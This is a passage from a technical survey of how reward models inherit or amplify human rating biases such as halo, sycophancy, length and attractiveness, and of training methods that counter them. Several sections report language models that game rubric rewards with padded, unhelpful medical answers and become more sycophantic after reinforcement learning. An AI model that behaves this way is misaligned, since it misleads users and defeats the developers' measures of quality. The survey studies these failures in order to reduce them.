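The same audit found that reward models penalise expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers cut the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and all five models favoured blunt wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. Similarly, crowdworkers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues missed more errors in assertive answers. But people didn't judge Fein's pairs, so the audit can't show whether the reward models learned the bias from their raters or how its strength compares with the raters' own.

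In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had people and reward models judge the same pairs of answers. They studied five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to reverse the exaggeration, so that both versions contained artifacts of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, also scored the pairs.

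On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's. The change of sign is more important than the difference in size, though Bharadwaj and colleagues emphasise size, describing the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences. These people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions, and the reward model favoured them. Turning scores into winners can make a mild preference look strong, but it is unlikely to reverse the preference, so it probably doesn't explain the opposite signs.

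Voting noise could account for much of their other main result, that the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the plainer version in every pair. A majority of three will then favour it in only 65% of pairs, so a reward model that rightly scored it higher every time would still conflict with the majority in 35%. A second panel of three people would have shown how much conflict to expect from voting noise.

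The features also behaved differently from one another:

| Feature | In training pairs where only one answer had it, how often the labels favoured that answer | Reward models compared with people on the rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| List structure | 65.5% | Favoured it about equally often |
| Jargon | 54.4% | Favoured it much more often |
| Flattering agreement | – | Favoured it slightly less often |
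| Vagueness | – | Favoured it much more often |

The inconsistency over lists looks inherited. Jargon is the best candidate for amplification, since a slight preference for it in the labels became a strong one in the scores. One explanation follows from the omitted-variable formula, because experts use technical terms and also tend to be right. Another is that the rewritten answers contained far more jargon than anything in the training data. The study's results don't distinguish between these explanations. Its new judges also weren't the people who labeled the training data, so it doesn't compare any reward model with its own raters. Repeating the study with the models' actual score differences and each pair's vote share would put the models' and judges' preferences on one scale.

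### Whether training makes the bias worse

A bias in reward scores doesn't always reach the language model. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model for 600 steps with one of the reward models that had penalised doubt in Fein's audit. Ordinary training barely changed the language model's expressed confidence or its accuracy. When the researchers subtracted points for length, the answers became shorter as intended, but the language model also became overconfident and did worse on open-ended factual questions, though its score on a multiple-choice test did not change.

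The reward model was the same each time, so a list of its biases could not have predicted which of them would appear in the answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove more broadly that no score computed on a fixed test set can establish that a correction has removed a bias rather than moved it to another feature. The developer also has to measure several features in the answers that the language model writes after training.

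The evidence on sycophancy covers more of the steps between human ratings and the finished model. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis in which Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. So the human labels partly reflect a preference for agreement.

To test whether reward models have it too, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. That is a lot for questions with known answers, though the correcting answers scored higher on average for most of them.

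They then let a reward model choose among more and more answers from a different language model. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often on questions where the average score favoured agreement, and less often on the other questions. The language model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

This is good evidence that selection amplifies the reward model's bias. It doesn't show that the reward model is more biased than the raters, because nobody collected human choices between the same answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected such choices for flattering agreement, and their reward models favoured it slightly less than people did. Reward models may therefore favour sycophancy about as much as people do, with the amplification coming afterwards.

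### Halo and the pictures of faces

None of these studies measures halo. A liking for lists or agreement is a weight in the overall verdict, whereas a halo effect changes the rating of a separate aspect. Both can contribute to the same weight. Suppose a list makes annotators rate an answer 0.2 points more correct than it is, and each point of perceived correctness adds 0.9 to the log odds of choosing it. Halo then contributes 0.18 to the weight on lists. If annotators also like lists for their own sake, and this adds another 0.12, the total is the 0.30 from the earlier example. A reward model trained on choices inherits the 0.30, but the choices alone can't separate the two parts.

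The nearest evidence comes from a study of images. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were computer-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Among the 47 people whose answers counted, those told to rank by image quality still tended to place the real face they found more attractive above the other one (p = 0.0018). The tendency was stronger among those told to rank by aesthetic preference, but favoring attractive faces is hardly a bias in that task.

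The ranking by image quality looks like a halo effect, with a face's attractiveness influencing how participants judged the quality of the picture. But participants rated attractiveness after ranking the pictures, so a sharp, well-lit photograph may have made its subject look more attractive. Mannering and colleagues assumed that the real photographs were of comparable quality and had no independent measurements of it.

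To test reward models, researchers edited 100 photographs along 40 facial attributes, one at a time, and checked which edits went with higher scores. In four of five models trained on human preferences, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with score of all 40 attributes, between 0.49 and 0.68. Attractiveness did not rank first in either of two comparison models that were not trained on preferences, which points to the preference data as a source. In the fifth preference-trained model, ImageReward, the correlation was only 0.30. Its annotators had been told to judge fidelity and how well the picture matched the prompt, with less emphasis on personal taste. The lower correlation is consistent with models inheriting the preference for attractiveness from their training data, although the models differ in other ways too.

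Optimising pictures for reward then made the bias extreme. Mannering and colleagues asked the image generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimised the results over 20 steps with one of the reward models. The predicted attractiveness of the faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Few people would call that a better response to the request, but the study didn't test this. The people in the first experiment also judged different pictures from those the reward models judged, and the results are in different units, so the study can't show whether the reward models were more biased than people.

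Sunkavalli's comparison of halo in people and language models can't reveal inheritance either, because those judges had not learned from those people's scores.

### A study that would measure halo in both

No published study appears to have measured halo both in a set of human ratings and in the scores of a reward model trained on them. Researchers could do this by combining existing study designs.

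Researchers would collect two sets of ratings for the same few thousand answers. One group of annotators would rate correctness, clarity and overall quality together. Another group would rate each in a separate task, as in Ito and Kashima's experiment, but with the same pay per rating. The first set should show a stronger halo effect. The researchers would then train one reward model on each set to predict all three ratings, starting from the same language model, and repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

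The test would use 200 new answers, each in four versions: right or wrong, and clear or muddled. New annotators from both groups and both reward models would rate the correctness of these versions, with each annotator seeing only one version of any answer. Dividing the effect of clearer writing on the correctness score by the effect of fixing the error gives a measure of halo that doesn't depend on the scale. The results for one group and its reward model might look like this:

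| | Rise in correctness score when the error is fixed | Rise when the writing is made clear | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Reward model trained on their ratings | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

Clear writing raises the reward model's scores less than the annotators', but a real error also changes the model's scores much less. The halo, measured as the ratio of the first effect to the second, is twice as large for the model (0.50) as for the annotators (0.25). With 800 independent human ratings and a standard deviation of 1.2 for each version, the annotators' ratio would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.34, which is narrow enough to distinguish 0.25 from 0.50 but not from 0.30.

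Training on two sets of ratings helps to show where the halo in a reward model comes from.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Each model's ratio is close to that of its own annotators | Inheritance |
| Both ratios are higher than those of the annotators | Amplification, probably because the models read correctness poorly |
| The two models have the same ratio although their annotators differed | The starting model, or a link between clarity and correctness in the training answers |

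To test whether the effect reaches finished answers, the researchers could have each reward model choose the best of ten answers by predicted overall quality. Experts would then count the factual errors in the chosen answers and compare the counts with those for ten answers picked at random. If the model trained on separate ratings chose equally clear answers with fewer errors, halo in the original ratings would have measurably increased the errors users see.

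## Training on feedback whose parts disagree

A developer who finds conflicts in a dataset has to decide whether to train on the overall judgments, the component judgments and the raters' identities, and whether to change the data first. The best choice depends mostly on what caused the conflicts, because several methods that reduce random error don't reduce the halo effect.

### Using only the overall judgment

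The simplest option is to train the reward model on the overall choices and keep the component ratings for auditing. Halo in the component ratings then can't affect the model, although halo that influenced the choices still can. The choices may also reflect qualities that the rating form left out, such as tone.

A single score gives little warning when a reward model starts rewarding the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model against a reward model that had learned only from choices. The language model's answers became more complex and wordier, while their scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. The attribute scores came from the team's own rival reward model, so they aren't an independent check, but the team's separate reference model didn't rate the answers highly either.

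### One score for each component

A reward model can instead have several outputs, called heads, each of which predicts one component rating. An influential early example is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built from a reward model that had already learned from choices. They froze that model and fitted 19 heads to ratings from eight datasets. A small second network, the gate, then reads the prompt and decides how much each head counts:

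reward = g1(prompt) × r1 + … + g19(prompt) × r19

The gate sets the weights from the prompt alone, and they are never negative and add up to 1. Safety can therefore count heavily when a prompt invites dangerous advice and hardly at all in a maths question, but the gate can't apply a veto that depends on how bad the answer is.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better answer, compared with 83.6 for the choice-based model it started from. It was also trained on more data, so the heads may not account for all of the improvement.

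Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, and non-negative weights can't cancel a bias that the scores share. The team therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each score, chosen to bring its correlation with verbosity to zero on a reference dataset. The subtraction also removes credit that a longer answer deserves for being more complete. Mannering and colleagues likewise removed the attractiveness bias from image reward scores after training, but say that preventing it in the preference data needs more work.

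A developer could try the same method on halo by subtracting each answer's average component rating from its component ratings. This removes halo if halo raises every component equally, but it also removes real overall quality, because an answer rated 5, 5, 5 and one rated 1, 1, 1 both become 0, 0, 0. The remaining differences can still contain useful information, even when the components are strongly correlated. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that people's perceptions of seven attributes were strongly correlated across models. They then removed the common part and found that participants who cared more about an attribute still gave relatively higher ratings to models that other people saw as strong on it.

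### Why averaging keeps the halo

Averaging the heads is a popular way to combine them, and it works well against errors that differ from one component to the next. It does not reduce halo, which is the same error repeated in every component. If a rater's fondness for tidy lists adds 0.5 points to each of five component scores, it also adds 0.5 points to their average.

Suppose each rating is the sum of real quality (variance 1), undeserved liking that affects every component equally (variance 0.25) and separate random error (variance 0.75). If the real qualities correlate at 0.5 and everything else is independent, the average of k ratings has the variance

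(1 + 0.5 × (k − 1)) / k + 0.25 + 0.75 / k

| Components averaged | Share from real quality | Share from halo | Share from random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 57% | 21% | 21% |
| 5 | 60% | 25% | 15% |

The average of five ratings is a better guide to quality than a single rating, but halo accounts for twice the share of its variation. Averaging the heads removes less random error, because training on many answers has already averaged out much of it. With no random error at all, halo would account for 20% of the variation in one head's scores and 29% in the average of five.

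### Multi-Head ProbeRM and the clarity problem

*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent model of this kind. The researchers first trained a language model on 95,017 choices and froze it. Two AI judges, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash, then scored about 20,000 answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, instruction following, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. Five heads learned to predict the judges' average scores, and the reward is the unweighted average of their predictions.

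The larger version of ProbeRM picked the answer that professional teachers preferred in 64.4% of 1,000 pairs from educational apps, compared with 56.5% for the best earlier reward model tested. But using five heads improved the ranking only slightly. Across four benchmarks and two model sizes, the five-head version averaged 67.0%, and a version with one head trained on the average of the five targets averaged 66.4%. A small difference is expected, because in ordinary linear regression the average of five fitted heads equals one head fitted to the average, and ProbeRM's heads differ only slightly from linear regression. The main benefit of the five heads is a separate score for each quality, so it matters whether each score measures the quality it is named after.

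To test this, Wang and colleagues took 200 good answers and damaged one quality at a time, and people checked the edits. The table shows the average fall in each head's score for two of the five kinds of damage.

| Damaged quality | Accuracy head | Compliance head | Clarity head | Coverage head | Fidelity head | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
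| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

For every kind of damage, the matching head's score fell most. The team takes this as evidence that the heads distinguish the five qualities. Comparing each head's scores across the kinds of damage is less reassuring, because all five heads' scores changed most after the clarity edits. The accuracy head's score fell four times as much when the editors damaged clarity as when they damaged accuracy.

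The clarity edits may have been more drastic, and garbling an explanation can make it inaccurate. Still, on these figures, a clear version with a factual error would score about 0.6 points higher than a muddled but accurate one. Having the two AI judges score the edited answers would help show where the problem comes from. If their accuracy scores also fell more for the clarity edits, the heads learned the pattern from their labels.

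### Training on both together

Zhang and colleagues train a choice head and several attribute heads on one shared representation of the answer. The training penalty adds the two goals:

penalty = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + Σ (predicted attribute − rated attribute)²

The two parts can use different answers, which helps because choices are much easier to collect than careful attribute ratings. The attribute ratings are meant to make the shared representation capture differences that choices alone would miss. The choices help place answers correctly when attribute ratings are scarce.

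With a 7-billion-parameter model and 40,000 choices, joint training raised the choice head's RewardBench score from 68.5 to 77.8 and the attribute heads' score from 66.0 to 79.9. Extra data can't explain all of the improvement, because the attribute heads also improved, from 51.3 to 56.8, in another test where the choices were derived from the attribute ratings themselves.

The team also proves that joint training reduces prediction error, but the proof assumes that the overall and attribute scores rise together and that the estimates have almost no systematic error. Halo makes the first assumption easier to satisfy but violates the second. Suppose halo inflates a predicted score by 0.4 points and the estimate has a variance of 0.09. The mean squared error is 0.4² + 0.09 = 0.25. If joint training halves the variance, the error falls to 0.205, but more data of the same kind cannot reduce it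 below 0.16.

The simplest way to combine attribute heads trained on HelpSteer2 is to average all five, but this also raises an answer's score for being wordy, because the attributes include verbosity and complexity.

### Pairs that differ in one quality

Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, creates new training pairs whose labels don't depend on a rater's impression. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible. Crome labels the better version as preferred. For the leap-year question, it could pair answer B with a copy that has the same list and tone but the right rule for 1900. Because both versions have the same tidy list, only the corrected rule can explain the label.

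Crome also takes pairs of answers, attaches an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. If d is the difference between the two rewards, the penalty for a tie is

−½ × [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)]

The loss on a pair labelled as a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the model gives both answers the same reward, and rises to 1.13 when the rewards are 2 points apart. Training on ties teaches the model not to reward length or layout when neither answer is useful.

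With a 9-billion-parameter model, Crome raised the RewardBench score from 79.1 to 85.5, mostly through gains on safety questions. Versions of Crome that included some kind of tie did better than one with only the edited pairs. On the difficult chat questions, an earlier augmentation method scored 69.2 and Crome scored 65.8.

Of the options here, this one addresses halo most directly, but the rewriting model has to get the facts right, and its edits may leave awkward phrases that the reward model learns to detect. Crome also trains only an overall score. A developer could train a correctness head on the edited pairs, but not on the ties, because a false answer is still false when attached to another question. A head trained on those ties would learn to let relevance affect correctness, much as Hosking's crowdworkers did.

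### Rubrics and the trouble with adding up

Rubric-based rewards replace a few broad components with many narrow criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question, guided by a reference answer. They turned these into a reward in two ways. One was a sum of yes-or-no verdicts, with essential criteria weighted 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. The other gave a judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score from 1 to 10.

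The single score did best overall. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response contains correct information", did worse than criteria written for each question. Specific criteria should also reduce the halo effect, but asking for a single score loses some of that benefit.

Adding up the verdicts creates a different problem. Suppose the leap-year rubric has five equally weighted criteria:

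| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Says that leap years are divisible by 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the exception for century years | Yes | No |
| Explains why the calendar needs the extra day | Yes | Yes |
| Gives an example | No | Yes |
| Mentions 29 February | No | Yes |

Answer B wins 4 to 3 without a halo effect, because its two easy extras outweigh the exception it leaves out. A language model can learn during training to add such extras.

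*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that this happened in medical advice. After training with a weighted sum, a small model's score on the usual kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctor-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. Cutting answers by 42% did not restore the score, so length alone wasn't the cause.

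The researchers then grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the loss without changing the wording. Their full method, ProRubric, also gives each group a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. It reached 36.8 on the doctors' criteria and 35.0 on the usual rubric. The untrained model still scored far higher on the doctors' criteria, although a language model scored both measures.

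Criteria also have to be grouped carefully, because the grouping can change the winner. If the first three leap-year criteria form one group and the last two another, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If the explanation is moved to the second group, B wins by the same margin. A high score in one group can still offset a low score in another, so an error in a fact that has to be right must override the other scores.

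*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) emphasises that changing the weights is a separate decision. Tripling the weight of the century exception would make A win the original sum, but B would still receive 4 of the 7 available points.

### What a formula leaves out

The objection to Dawes's formulas also applies to rubrics, because someone reading the whole answer can notice things that aren't on the list. In one of the medical answers, the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters. A doctor would object immediately, but the answer would lose no points for the delay on a checklist that covers only whether the advice is present. The experiments partly support this objection. Holistic scoring did best for Gunjal and colleagues, and in the fever study, scoring the same criteria as one list recovered nearly 40% of the loss, slightly more than grouping them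 did.

The best defence of a formula is that a developer can inspect what it omits. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a test, run before training, in which researchers made small edits to answers in 300 medical cases and recorded how the summed reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless, risky test did not lower the reward, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. The researchers could trace the lack of a penalty for the risky test to a missing criterion and write a failure clause to cover it. The same edits would reveal a fault in a holistic score, but not which part of the judgment had caused it.

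A developer can get some of both benefits by training on the formula and also asking people for overall choices on a sample. If people consistently reject the formula's winner, the developer can look for the missing criterion in the rejected answers.

### Deleting, reweighting and re-rating

Developers routinely delete data that seems contradictory. For ProbeRM, Wang and colleagues cut 117,492 pairs to 96,855 by removing ties, duplicates with conflicting labels, invalid answers, exact copies and overlaps with test sets. Much of this filtering is sensible, but a tie, or two opposite labels for the same pair, is evidence that the two answers are about equally good. Without that evidence, the reward model is freer to score one answer far above the other.

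Deleting every choice that conflicts with the component scores does more damage, because it teaches the reward model to treat a divided preference as nearly certain. Take 100 pairs in which answer A is more correct and answer B is clearer. People choose A in 70 of them, but the developer's formula for combining the component scores favours A in all 100. A reward model trained on all 100 choices learns to score A higher by ln(70/30) = 0.85. If the developer deletes the 30 conflicting choices, every remaining label favours A, and the training loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, however large it becomes.

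These trade-offs are also the pairs that show how people weigh one component against another. In a Bradley–Terry model, the information a pair provides is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that people choose A. For the same difference in components, an evenly split pair is therefore about five times as informative as one that splits 95–5 (0.25 against 0.0475). Filtering out these trade-offs can remove much of a dataset's value even if the dataset stays large.

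Srivastava and colleagues filtered in the opposite direction, keeping the generated pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about. This makes sense when the label comes from a known edit, but with human labels, the pairs a model gets wrong also include misclicks.

Instead of deleting suspicious labels, a developer can allow for mistakes in the model. If raters click the wrong button with probability ε, then

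P(rater records A) = (1 − ε) × σ(d) + ε × (1 − σ(d))

Suppose ε is 2%. When the reward model gives the recorded choice a probability of only 1%, the label's pull on the scores falls from 0.99 to 0.32. At a probability of 40%, it falls only from 0.60 to 0.57. This greatly reduces the influence of likely slips without much affecting ordinary disagreements. It won't help with halo, because halo errors are systematic and often look plausible.

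Label smoothing is a related technique that discourages overconfident predictions. In four comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, it raised the RewardBench score twice, made no difference once and lowered it once.

Re-rating is safer but more expensive. Annotators should also re-rate a random sample of the judgments that seemed consistent. If they revisit only the conflicts, mistakes that match the component scores will remain, and the corrected data will make the formula look better than it is.

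### Modelling individual raters

When consistent raters disagree, the developer can keep their labels separate and estimate how each person uses the scale. Raj gives each PRISM participant a slope and an offset:

predicted rating = slope × reward + offset

When the method pulls someone's slope towards the group average, the weight on their own estimate is τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² is the variance of slopes between people and V is the uncertainty of that person's slope. If τ² is 4 and V is 12, the person's own estimate gets a weight of 25%.

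As long as the slope is positive, this can't change which of two answers the model expects someone to prefer, and accuracy on pairs stayed the same. The Bradley–Terry penalty fell by 5.7% on average, but it hardly changed for the typical pair. Most of the improvement came from hard pairs judged by a minority of unusual raters.

An offset corrects for a generous rater, and a slope for one who uses only part of the scale. Neither removes halo, because Maya's liking for one answer's joke raises that answer and no others. Removing it takes a separate term for each rater's impression of each answer, as in Ito and Kashima's model:

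rating = quality of the component + rater's leniency + rater's impression of the answer + error

Estimating this requires several raters and several components for each answer, and their model had mixed results.

*AGORA* (2026) describes a model for combining AI judges that differ in reliability. It treats an answer's qualities as correlated, so a coherence rating also counts as evidence about relevance. This uses the ratings efficiently when the qualities really are correlated. But if the correlation comes partly from halo effects, the model will raise its correctness estimate for a clear but wrong answer.

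### Matching the method to the audit

Developers can combine several of these options, for example by re-rating likely slips before joint training. Whichever they choose, they should set aside some answers with planted errors and use them to compare the new reward model with one trained on choices alone. Predicting the original labels better is not enough, since a model can do that by copying the halo effect more closely.

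| What the audit found | What to do | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Component ratings add little to the overall judgment, and planted errors lower it as they should | Train on the overall judgment alone | Features that the single score rewards unnoticed |
| Components correlate much more within annotators than between them | Don't train separate heads on these ratings. Take each component from different people, or use the overall choices | Impressions that all the annotators share |
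| Annotators agree, but their correctness ratings fail a fact-check | Add pairs that differ in one checked fact | Traces of the editing that give the label away |
| Components pass tests with planted errors and predict verdicts on new prompts | Use a stated formula or joint training | Descriptive scales such as verbosity in the average |
| Annotators apply a veto | Build the veto into the formula | Too few unsafe answers to test it |
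| Conflicts share an unlisted quality, such as tone | Keep the choices and add the missing component | A quality that is just as common where there is no conflict |
| A few violations with a large lead | Re-rate them, or allow for slips in the model | Re-rating only the conflicts |
| Consistent annotators weigh components differently | Train on vote shares or model individual raters | Minority preferences that disappear in a majority vote |
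| Verdicts change when the same person repeats them | Collect more ratings and treat the pairs as close | Deleting them and becoming overconfident |
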